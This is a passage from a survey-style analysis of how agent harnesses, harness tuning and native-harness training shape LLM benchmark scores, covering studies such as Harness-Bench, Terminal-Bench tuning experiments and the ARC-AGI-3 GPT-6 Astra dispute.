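where rₕ is the share of runs that end with an answer and qₕ is the average score of those answers. An agent that answers 80% of questions and averages 0.9 on them scores 0.72 overall.

Comparing qₕ directly would penalize a harness for answering hard questions that others leave blank, so Wang and colleagues also compared scores on only the runs where all five harnesses produced an answer. They made ten comparisons, one for each of five models on calculation and on retrieval. In nine of the ten, the harnesses differed more in how often they answered than in how well they scored on the shared questions.

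In retrieval, some large gaps between harnesses come mainly from how often the model produces an answer. Gemma 4 answered in 57% to 91% of its runs, depending on the harness, but its accuracy on the shared questions only ranged from 87% to 90%. Multiplying the lowest and highest answer rates by an accuracy of 0.88 gives overall scores of 0.50 and 0.80, close to the actual range of 0.49 to 0.78.

The "nine of ten" comparison is misleading because scores are so low. Qwen3.6's answer rate ranged from 46% to 100%, a difference of 0.54, while its scores on the shared questions ranged from 0.10 to 0.16. But each extra answer adds only 0.13 on average, so the whole difference in answer rates changes the overall score by only about 0.07, roughly the same as the difference in quality. Wang and colleagues also calculated how much variation each factor would produce on its own, which corrects for this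 problem. By that measure, the answer rate was the larger factor in seven of the ten comparisons, with a median share of 61%. This split is still approximate, because harnesses that answer more questions often score lower on them.

Retrieval with GPT-OSS and GLM-4.7-Flash is an exception to the general pattern. Their accuracy on the shared questions varied by about 30 points between harnesses, so the harness also changed the quality of their answers.

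An agent's score can depend on where it puts its answers. About 14% of the calculation answers and 17% of the retrieval answers appeared only in the agent's final message, not in the file the task asked for. Wang and colleagues accepted answers in either place. If they had graded only the files, Nemotron-3.5's retrieval scores would have fallen from 55–71% to 20–43%, and the harnesses would have ranked differently for some models.

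ZeroClaw has an optional check that reminds the model to write a missing file. Turning it on raised Qwen3.6's retrieval score from 42 to 51. ZeroClaw and Qwen3.6 scored 67 in the main experiment, where answers in the final message also counted, so the reminder may mainly help when the grader requires a file. A similar check in Hermes prompted GPT-OSS to submit four more answers, but all four were wrong, since a reminder can only help a model that already knows the answer.

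### Qwen3.8 in Goose

Qwen3.8 scores 25.9 points in Goose and 65.1 in OpenCode, the largest gap on Harness-Bench's general tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 261 runs in each harness to find the cause. In Goose, Qwen3.8 made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, and 68 of them were attempts to read a file with a tool called "read" or "read_file". OpenCode has such a tool, but in Goose the model is supposed to read text files through the command line, and the only dedicated reading tool is for images. Qwen3.8 also tried to open text files with the image tool 273 times, on 153 tasks.

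These errors alone can't explain the gap. Calls to missing tools affected only 33 tasks, about 13% of those inspected. Image tool errors affected many more, but DeepSeek Pro and DeepSeek Flash made the same kind of mistake in Goose and still scored within 3 points of their OpenCode results. In a sample of 80 runs, Qwen3.8 recovered from 40 of its 41 tool errors.

Even when the agent recovered from an error, it often didn't finish the work. In one task, Qwen3.8 had to restore a set of calibration certificates. It noticed that it was using the wrong tool with an incomplete filename, then repeated both mistakes in its next calls. It eventually read the right file and queried the database, but it never wrote a plan and finished with six required files missing. In OpenCode, it wrote the plan by its eighth request, carried it out and scored 92. In two other tasks, Qwen3.8 worked out most of the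 right decisions in Goose but kept reconsidering the details and never produced the files.

Yao and colleagues chose these cases from tasks where Goose scored zero and OpenCode scored at least 80, so they aren't typical. Half of Qwen3.8's runs in Goose ended within five requests, compared with a median of 15 in OpenCode. On tasks where it scored below 80, Qwen3.8 averaged about 4 to 5 points in Goose and 29 to 36 in OpenCode, which suggests that many Goose runs produced almost nothing. These ranges follow from its mean scores and the shares of tasks that reached 80 and 100 points. The published traces show several ways a run can go wrong, but not why so many Goose runs ended so early.

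An analysis of variance counts the Qwen3.8 gap as interaction whether it comes from a poor fit between model and harness or from a bug. The cause hardly matters to someone planning to run Qwen3.8 in that version of Goose, since the agent will do badly either way. But it matters a lot for a general claim that some harnesses suit some models, because this one pair accounts for so much of the interaction in the grid.

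Making Goose accept "read" as another name for a command that displays a text file would test whether a small repair can remove the gap without changing how the harness works. Nobody appears to have tried this. If Qwen3.8 then scored about 60, most of the gap would have been a compatibility fault. If it still left tasks unfinished, the cause would be something more fundamental about how the model works in Goose.

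Repairs can themselves be unfair, because an evaluator who fixes only the faults they notice may favour the models they examined most closely. Wang and colleagues limited this risk by publishing every default they changed and why. Evaluators could also report scores before and after a repair, which would show how much of the interaction between model and harness came from the fault.

### Decisions the harness makes

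Some harnesses also give the model much less control than others. *Pairing Matters* (2026), which runs several coding models in every harness it tests, groups harnesses by this difference. In OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the model chooses each action. Other harnesses let the model direct the search for relevant code but control when it moves to the next phase. In the most restrictive ones, the model only produces the output for each stage of a fixed process.

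Zhang, Motaali and colleagues argue in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) that a score reflects the model only if the harness lets the model make the decisions the benchmark is meant to test. If a benchmark is meant to measure recovery from errors but the harness handles every error automatically, the score can't show how well the model recovers. Evaluators should then either let the model make those decisions or present the score as a result of the whole system.

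Their main example is ComtradeBench, a benchmark some of them had built earlier. The agent downloads trade records page by page from a simulated service that sometimes returns errors, duplicates or unwanted summary rows. The original harness retried failed requests, fetched the remaining pages, cleaned the data and submitted it. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The second half of the "double" confound was a faulty grader, which gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

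To separate the two problems, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran seven models on a single task, five times in the original harness and five times in one that left every decision to the model. They scored each run by comparing the submitted records with the true ones, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Model | Harness decides | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
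| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Here the harness's effect depended on the model about as strongly as it could. Moving the decisions into the harness made no difference to the four models that could already make them, but raised two others from complete failure to a perfect score.

The last column doesn't measure only decision-making, though, because giving a model full control can add demands that have little to do with the ability being tested. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records when the harness handled the paging and wrote the output file, but submitted an empty set when it had to write out every record itself. On a larger task with 750 records, no model could score well because of the limit on output length.

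MH-Lab's hidden tools show another limitation of the argument. The models chose which tool to use, often correctly, but the harness rejected the call because of its form. Even when a model makes every decision, its score can depend on how well the harness's interface suits it.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also tested three models on tau-bench in each of its four built-in harnesses. Changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 0.267, and GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness but came last in another. The harness accounted for 2.9% of the variation in outcomes and the model for 0.8%. Differences between tasks accounted for much of the rest.

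These numbers are weak evidence because each model-harness pair ran only 15 tasks, once each. A difference of 0.267 is four tasks, or about two standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb. Three models and four harnesses give 18 comparisons between two harnesses on the same model, so one difference of that size could easily appear by chance. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues report that none of their tests were significant and present the results only as estimates. One of the four harnesses is a few-shot harness, which may be the one whose results the HAL team threw out.

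### Whether better models need less harness

Many of these components make up for something a model does badly, so they should matter less as models improve. Fan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Plans did little to improve the accuracy of their stronger models, and models that were good with the command line did not need ready-made tools. On ComtradeBench, the strongest models did just as well without the harness's help. In Harness-Bench, the scores of higher-scoring models also tended to vary less between harnesses, though this tendency is weak without the two lowest-scoring models.

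However, a more capable model can't overcome every limit. Qwen3.6 was the better of the two models on browser work in MH-Lab, yet it lost the most when its history no longer fit in the context. Tool restrictions and time limits can also stop a strong model. A stronger model may even benefit more from a good harness, because it can use what the harness offers. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 gained far more from switching to Claude Code than Opus 4.1 did.

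The effect of complete harnesses also doesn't shrink steadily as models get stronger. In Harness-Bench, the best model, GPT Sol, had a fairly steady average score across harnesses, but the share of tasks on which it earned full credit ranged from 23% in Claude Code to 32% in Hermes. That range is wider than for six of the nine weaker models.

The claim is therefore more convincing for some components than for others. Help with planning, editing or recovering from simple errors probably becomes less valuable as models learn to do these things themselves. Any model still needs enough context, working tools and a way to deliver the result. Stronger models also attempt longer tasks, which could make managing their history more important again.

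A component that no longer improves accuracy can still lower the cost, as plans did for the stronger models Fan and colleagues tested. The evidence on individual components comes mostly from open-weight models, the largest with 550 billion parameters. Nobody has published a similar set of tests for the strongest models of late 2026.

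## Harnesses tuned for one model, and models trained in one harness

Some of the fit between a model and a harness is deliberate. Engineers revise a harness until it works well with the model they use, and developers train models to work in their own harnesses. Either practice can bias a comparison of models, even when every model runs in the same harness on the same tasks.

### A false gap between two equal models

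Suppose models A and B are equally good, and each solves 50 of 100 tasks in a simple harness. An engineer runs model A on the tasks, studies its failures, revises the harness and runs it again. After twenty revisions, she publishes the best score, 64%. She then runs model B once in the winning harness, and it scores 55%. In this invented case, the scores break down as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
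|---|---|---|
| Simple harness | 50 | 50 |
| Improvements that help any model on any task | +4 | +4 |
| Fit to model A | +3 | 0 |
| Fit to these 100 tasks | +3 | +1 |
| Luck of the best run | +4 | 0 |
| Published score | 64 | 55 |

Three points of the 9-point gap come from fitting the harness to model A. Perhaps model A kept calling a tool by the wrong name, and the engineer made the harness accept that name. Model B may repeatedly make an equally harmful mistake, but nobody looked at its failures.

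Another 2 points come from fitting the harness to the benchmark's tasks, for example with a hint about a file format that a few of them require. Such a hint can inflate both models' scores. It widens the gap only because the engineer based her hints on the tasks that model A failed.

The last 4 points come from reporting the best of twenty noisy scores, whereas Model B had only one try. If all twenty versions were equally good and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best of the twenty would on average score 1.87 × 2.5 = 4.7 points too high. The table assumes a bit less because some versions are better than others.

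Running model A again in the winning harness would remove the luck and shrink the gap to 5 points. Switching to new tasks would shrink it to 3. Those 3 points would remain however many tasks the engineer added, until someone put the same work into tuning a harness for model B.

### Tuning a harness on Terminal-Bench

*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the harness. The team repeatedly had agents analyse the records of failed runs, then revised the prompt, the tools and the code that runs around each model call. The new harness makes the model check its work before it finishes and warns it when it keeps editing the same file.

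Some of the changes suit the benchmark more than everyday work. The harness gives the model notices that automated tests will grade its work and that time is running out, but Trivedy notes that real coding rarely has strict time limits. Part of the gain may also come from reasoning effort, which leaderboards usually treat as part of the model. Runs at the highest effort throughout scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% at the next level down, because many of them timed out. The final version uses the highest effort only for planning and checking. Trivedy doesn't give the effort level behind the 52.8%.

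Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% in an earlier version of the harness. Trivedy says it scored lower because the team didn't repeat the improvement process with Claude. The 6.9-point gap between the two models is therefore not evidence that GPT-5.2-Codex is better. It also doesn't show how well the finished harness works with Claude, because nobody reported that run.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated harness tuning, starting from a harness whose only tool was a command line. In each round, GPT-5.4 attempted all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, analysed its failures and edited the harness, and the system undid edits that didn't work as predicted. After ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, they tested other models in the best resulting harness without changing it further.

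| Model | Starting harness | Tuned harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort (used for tuning) | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | – | – | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | – | – | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 |

The three models from other developers gained 7.2 points on average, almost exactly as much as GPT-5.4, the model used for tuning. In log-odds, they gained 0.30 and GPT-5.4 gained 0.38. So most of the improvement doesn't seem to be specific to GPT-5.4.

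The same model gained less at other effort levels, and Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the tuning fitted the harness's step and time limits to high effort. Luck may also have contributed, because they chose the harness that scored highest with GPT-5.4 at high effort. The run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.0 points for a score based on 89 tasks with two runs each. Even if all ten versions had been equally good, the highest score would, on average, have been 1.8 to 4.6 points too high.

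The gains hardly carried over to SWE-bench Verified, where the tuned harness scored 75.6% and the starting harness 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500, although the tuned harness used 12% fewer tokens. One reason may be that the tuned harness's memory holds 12 lessons from Terminal-Bench. Adding only that memory to the starting harness raised the Terminal-Bench score to 75.3%. SWE-bench Verified scores may also depend less on the harness, as Liu and Han's results for finished products suggest.

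### Whether the gains survive on new tasks

Testing on new tasks from the same benchmark would distinguish between these two explanations. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Lin and colleagues' method on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They switched off a component that looks up published harnesses, because some of those harnesses already fit the benchmark. They tuned the harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested that version on the remaining 34.

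| Model | Starting harness | Tuned harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method overfits severely, but their evidence is too weak to support this, because tuning gained only 2.1 points on average (from 67.6% to 69.7%) even on the tasks used for tuning. The experiment could also have missed a real gain of several points, since it had 34 test tasks, each worth almost 3 points. They ran the search for only five rounds, half as many as Lin and colleagues.

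They also raised the average score from 67.6% to 82.0% without changing the harness, by making five attempts at each task and using the benchmark's own tests to pick a successful one. A developer who chooses among attempts this way would see a larger gain than Lin and colleagues got from tuning.

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence, in *Meta-Harness*, that a harness tuned on one model can help others. They had Claude Code write 109 harnesses that show a model relevant solved problems before it attempts a new olympiad maths problem. They chose the best one using GPT-OSS-20B on 250 problems, then tested it on 200 new problems. Compared with no retrieval, GPT-OSS-20B gained 3.0 points, and four models not used in the search gained between 1.6 and 8.7, or about 5 on average. (The paper describes all five models as held out, but GPT-OSS-20B was used in the search.) The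 harness was only 1.3 points better on average than a standard keyword search. Finding examples for a maths problem is also much simpler than running a long agent task, where tool formats and stopping rules matter.

For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Lee and colleagues tuned their harnesses on the same 89 tasks they used for scoring. They argue that the benchmark is too small to split into tuning and test sets and that other teams do the same, and they checked the resulting harnesses for text copied from particular tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% in their harness and 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, one of the two harnesses they started from, a gain of less than two tasks. Across the ten harnesses they list, Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 81.8%, so LangChain's 59.6% was near the bottom of that range.

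None of these experiments directly measures the bias in the invented example. That would require tuning one harness for model A and another for model B with the same effort, then running both models in both harnesses. Lin and colleagues write that a harness tuned for one model often underperforms on another. All the other models they tested improved, but the comparison was with a bare starting harness, so those models could still have done worse than they would in harnesses tuned for them.

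### The model that does the tuning

When a language model revises the harness, the result also depends on that model. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, a benchmark from Scale AI, compared five such optimizers. Each received a simple agent and a limited number of test runs, and had to improve the agent's harness. The agent's own model stayed fixed. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the optimizer achieved on hidden test tasks:

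g = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

If an agent improves from 40% to 70%, g is 0.5. The optimizers are agents too, so each ran both in OpenCode and in its developer's own harness. Switching the optimizer's model changed g by 0.142 on average, compared with 0.079 for switching its harness. These results measure how well agents can tune other agents, so they don't show that models matter more than harnesses on ordinary tasks.

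The benchmark's test tasks were hidden, so its results also show that tuning can improve performance on new tasks. The best optimizer, Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode, achieved 63% of the possible improvement on questions about documents and 29% on Terminal-Bench. Wang, Zhu and colleagues may have found no gain partly because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 already did well in their starting harness, while Ursekar and colleagues deliberately started with weak harnesses.

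In most runs, the final test score was lower than the best score recorded while the optimizer was choosing between versions. One would expect such a drop from picking the best of several noisy results, although Ursekar and colleagues point out that the hidden tasks may have been harder.

### Models trained in their developer's harness

A model can also adapt to a harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it trains its models in conversations that keep the models' private reasoning, and that it summarises these conversations when they grow too long. ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude, which outsiders could not easily copy. They say their data can't confirm this.

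Telling such an advantage apart from a harness that is good for every model takes at least two developers' models in both developers' harnesses. With y for the score of each pair, the native advantage is

[y(Claude, Claude Code) − y(Claude, Codex)] − [y(GPT, Claude Code) − y(GPT, Codex)]

Each bracket measures how much better Claude Code is than Codex for one model. If Claude Code is 5 points better for both, the result is zero. If it is 5 points better for Claude and 5 points worse for GPT, the result is 10, which is 5 points per model.

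*SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark for building business software, ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands, so each model's results in its native harness can be compared with its results in the others. It found that the commercial harnesses often did better than OpenHands, which is open-source. It attributes this to closer integration with files, the terminal and error messages, which would help any model, not only one native to the harness.

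Most other studies compare a native harness only with general ones. *AgencyBench* (2026) reports the largest advantage for a native harness, an effect it calls "Ecosystem Synergy". Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 20.5% when it moved from the benchmark's own harness to Anthropic's agent software. But GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, from other developers, also improved there, by 10.6% and 8.6%. This suggests that part of Claude's gain came from a generally better harness, unless those developers had trained their models for Anthropic's software, which *AgencyBench* considers possible. Kimi K2 Thinking did best in the benchmark's own harness. The comparison covers only 10 scenarios, so these percentages are uncertain.

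In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents improve a language model by training it further, native harnesses beat OpenCode for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 17.1% in Claude Code and 17.3% in OpenCode. Most of these configurations were run only once. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which agents build other agents, also found that models did better on most tasks in their native harnesses than in the benchmark's own harness. But the native harnesses tended to ignore the budget and used two to three times as many tokens, so it isn't clear how much of their lead comes from a better fit between model and harness.

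**Evidence of little or no advantage.** The most careful test is METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Critics doubted METR's general-purpose harnesses, which *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls "almost certainly worse" than Claude Code and Codex. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in its own simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in its own Triframe harness, which compares several possible actions before each step. It then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code in 50.7% of the resamples, practically a tie, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex in only 14.5%.

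The comparison may slightly favour METR's harnesses. Preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and GPT-5 does the opposite, so METR compared each native harness with the better of its own two. METR also developed Triframe with OpenAI's o1-preview, although it considers the harness suited to reasoning models in general. Claude Code and Codex are mainly designed for use with a person present, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. A shortage of tokens probably didn't hold the products back, since quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

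Claude models also did worse in Anthropic's software than in at least one alternative on two other benchmarks. In *CocoaBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.0% in OpenClaw, 25.5% in Claude Code and 15.7% in the benchmark's own harness, so Claude Code looks better or worse depending on which of the other two it is compared with. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents on very long histories, found that Claude Opus 4.5 did worse in Anthropic's agent software than without it. The software encouraged the model to delegate work to parallel copies of itself, which filled the context with irrelevant material before the model understood the task.

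HarnessOpt-Bench gives the most balanced picture, because it ran models from three developers on the same four tasks. The table shows their average gains (g):

| Optimizer | Native harness | In native harness | In OpenCode | Tasks on which native did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 0.26 | 0.27 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 0.28 | 0.21 | 2 of 4 |
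| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 of 4 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi CLI | 0.32 | 0.24 | 4 of 4 |

Ursekar and colleagues found that native harnesses won 9 of 20 comparisons and were ahead by less than 0.02 on average. But some differences were large. On GAIA, both GPT models did much better in Codex than in any of the three shared harnesses.

Running in the native harness seems to help GPT models in Codex more often than Claude models in Claude Code. CAIS found that Codex raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models on SWE-bench Pro, and Lin and colleagues list GPT-5.4 at 71.9% in Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 62.9% in Terminus-2 and 47.2% in OpenCode. But it reached 69.7% in their bare command-line harness, only two tasks fewer than in Codex. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a large gain on CORE-Bench, but it has the lowest of the ten Opus 4.6 scores that Lee and colleagues list for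 Terminal-Bench 2.0. That low rank is partly due to tuning, because many of the other nine harnesses were built to do well on that benchmark. Evaluators can't assume that a model scores highest in its native harness, or that a general harness puts it at a disadvantage.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, a dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark brought these questions to a wider public. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the agent has to work out, and the score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

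The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize tested both at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
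|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, so the usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% reflects effort as well as harness. At equal effort, the harnesses' scores differ by 36 to 81 points. Effort matters far less in the Provider Adapter, where the model scores at least 96.7% at every level. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level.

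OpenAI had argued for such a harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. On this reading, the new harness removes a handicap. It contains no knowledge of the games and lets the model work as it did in training and does in OpenAI's products.

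The opposite reading is that OpenAI's model got help that its competitors didn't. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% Sol scored in the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to give every model the same simple interface, and because it believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

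OpenAI's argument is a convincing explanation of the low scores, but it doesn't justify comparing results from two harnesses. The improvement was already large within the Standard harness, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If one developer trains its models to rely on retained reasoning and another trains its models to write good notes, discarding the reasoning will hurt the first developer's models more. Finding out whether that happened here would require results for competing models run with their own developers' memory features.

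Models don't always score higher on these games in their developer's own harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Terra on the 25 public games, and it scored 4.6% in Codex and 21.1% in a simplified version of VISTA, a research harness built for visual games. Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost the same in Claude Code (44.3%) as in the simplified VISTA (43.3%).

ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes the two harnesses.

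### Remedies for unequal tuning

**Held-out tasks** are the simplest remedy. If the engineer in the invented example had set some tasks aside and run both models on them only once, the false gap would have shrunk from 9 points to 3. But a third of Terminal-Bench is only about 30 tasks, a small set for the final comparison. The tasks must also stay hidden, because any result a developer sees can influence the next revision. Held-out tasks can't remove the effect of the harness's fit to one model, because that fit helps on new tasks too.

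**Equal tuning budgets** address that remaining bias by giving each model its own harness, tuned with the same number of test runs. HarnessOpt-Bench enforces such a limit with a separate server that runs and counts the tests and keeps the hidden tasks out of reach. But an equal budget doesn't guarantee equally good tuning. With the same limit on test runs, the optimizers achieved between 7% and 63% of the possible improvement on the document questions. If each model tuned its own harness, the comparison would also measure its skill at tuning. Using the same optimizer for every model avoids this, though it may diagnose some models' failures better than others'. An equal budget also can't cancel out the years of work that may have gone into a harness before the comparison.

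**Tuning on outside models** means developing one harness with models that aren't in the comparison, so that nobody can fix one compared model's failures while ignoring another's. This takes less work than tuning a harness for each model, but the harness may still suit some of the compared models better by accident. In the Meta-Harness maths experiment, the four models not used in the search gained between 1.6 and 8.7 points. The outside models should come from several developers, because models from the same developer may behave in similar ways.

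**Letting each developer submit its own harness** gives every developer a reason to show its model at its best. The benchmark then compares complete systems, including how much each company spent on tuning. Developers without a harness of their own would be at a disadvantage. PostTrainBench ran GLM-4.7, MiniMax M2.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking in OpenCode because their developers had no harness of their own. The evaluator would also have to enforce a common budget, since the native harnesses in AppSci-Bench used far more tokens than they were supposed to.

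Submitted harnesses can also be hard to check. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's 81.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from its public code. *InferenceBench* (2026) notes that commercial harnesses may change between versions without public documentation of their prompts or retry rules. It therefore lists the versions it used, such as Claude Code 2.1.114 and Codex 0.125.0, and publishes the scripts that start them. This lets others test whether a later version changes the ranking, though it doesn't make the tuning equal.

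## Which test design answers which question

Even with fair tuning, an evaluator has to decide which model-harness pairs to run and how to turn their scores into a ranking. Four designs are common, and in the following invented example each design ranks a different model first. One company makes models A and B and sells them in its harness P. Another company makes models C and D and sells them in its harness Q. The third harness is a minimal research program that gives the model only a command line. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, ignoring noise.

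| | Minimal | P | Q | Average | Best | As sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 52 | 53 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| B | 56 | 60 | 61 | 59 | 61 | 60 |
| C | 48 | 66 | 51 | 55 | 66 | 51 |
| D | 50 | 54 | 64 | 56 | 64 | 64 |

A ranks first when every model runs in the minimal harness. B has the highest average over the whole grid, C has the highest score in any single harness, and D is the best product.

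| Design | Claim it supports | Main bias | Pairs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One locked harness | A is best in this harness | Favours models that suit the harness | 4 |
| Crossed grid | B is best on average over these harnesses | Depends on the choice of harnesses, and includes pairs nobody would use | 12 |
| Best harness for each model | C can reach the highest score | The best of several noisy scores is too high, especially for models with more harnesses to choose from | 12, then a fresh test of 4 |
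| Systems as sold | D's customers get the best results | Credits the model with its harness's strengths | 4 |

The designs give different results because the interaction between model and harness makes up 79% of the variation in this table, and every pair of models changes order at least once. Without interaction, the first three designs would all produce the same winner. The ranking of products could still differ, because a company might sell a weaker model in a better harness.

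### One harness for every model

Zhu and colleagues want a locked harness to become the default for comparing models. They liken it to a wind tunnel, which keeps the air the same for every wing but doesn't reproduce real flight. People who benchmark graphics cards also use one reference computer and don't compare scores from different setups.

The proposal would standardize how the harness calls the model, stores its history and handles its tool calls. Zhu and colleagues recommend smolagents, the basis of HAL's generalist harness, because it already has these functions. They also propose numbered releases of the standard, so that it can change without anyone comparing scores from different versions. Benchmark authors would still supply the instructions, tools and environment, and an automatic check of success for every task.

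The wind tunnel analogy is imperfect because developers train models in particular harnesses, while nobody trains a wing in a particular tunnel. Zhang and colleagues accept a locked harness as a valid design but object that any standard contains choices that suit some models better than others. GPT-5.4, for example, lost most of its lead over its nano version when CAIS switched from Terminus-2 to Codex. Numbered releases don't solve this, because the harness can still favour one model when both are tested on the same release. If a standard became influential, developers might train their models for it, which would make the comparison more even but a poorer guide to performance in other harnesses.

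Evaluators who use a locked harness haven't agreed on which one to use. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified in its own simple loop with a shell, a text editor in Anthropic's style and a patch tool in OpenAI's style. Newer OpenAI models get OpenAI's native shell and patch tools, so the harness isn't identical for every model. This may be fairer than strict uniformity if it gives each model a format it was trained to use. Epoch AI also numbers the versions of its harness. After the February 2026 upgrade raised scores, it retested key models and removed older results from its default chart.

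On SWE-bench Pro, CAIS uses Terminus-2, while Scale Labs mixes two harnesses. Scale's table ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro in mini-SWE-agent (46.1%) just above Claude Opus 4.5 in SWE-agent (45.9%). Each score has an interval of ±3.6 points, which is about the sampling error expected from 731 tasks. The interval doesn't include uncertainty from the change of harness.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses different test designs for different questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a ranking of models under "identical conditions". For this ranking, the company uses mini-SWE-agent for terminal tasks and its own harness, Stirrup, for some office and coding tasks. It switched from Terminus-2 to mini-SWE-agent in September 2026 and described the new harness as "model-agnostic", according to an announcement in The Code, a newsletter. But mini-SWE-agent never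 summarises the history, which could put models that rely on summaries at a disadvantage.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a second ranking, which compares complete systems. Each row is "an agent variant, not a model". If a product switches to another model after a safety refusal, the result still counts, as it would for a customer. The company also runs GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna in several harnesses. In each harness, both models use the same settings, which are those published for GLM-5.3-Flash if they exist and the harness's defaults otherwise. This could slightly favour GLM-5.3-Flash.

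### Disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues would let evaluators use different harnesses, provided they describe each one. Their Harness Card divides a harness into seven layers. The last column shows the entries for the fullest harness in their experiment.

| Layer | What to disclose, for example | Entry for the full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, network access, time and step limits | Docker; 50 steps of up to 120 seconds |
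| Tool | List of tools, format of errors | Task-relevant tools; structured errors |
| Context | Token limit, summaries, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens; summaries; five retrieved steps |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, retries, stopping rule | Three attempts; return to earlier checkpoints |
| Observability | Logs and checkpoints | Full logs; last ten checkpoints |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checks, tests | Self-checks; output validation; anomaly detection |
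| Governance | Permissions, human approval | List of permitted actions |

The short card leaves out a lot. Zhang and colleagues needed 25 rows to describe their three harnesses in enough detail for someone to repeat the experiment. Even a complete card shows only how two harnesses differ, not how much each difference affects the score.

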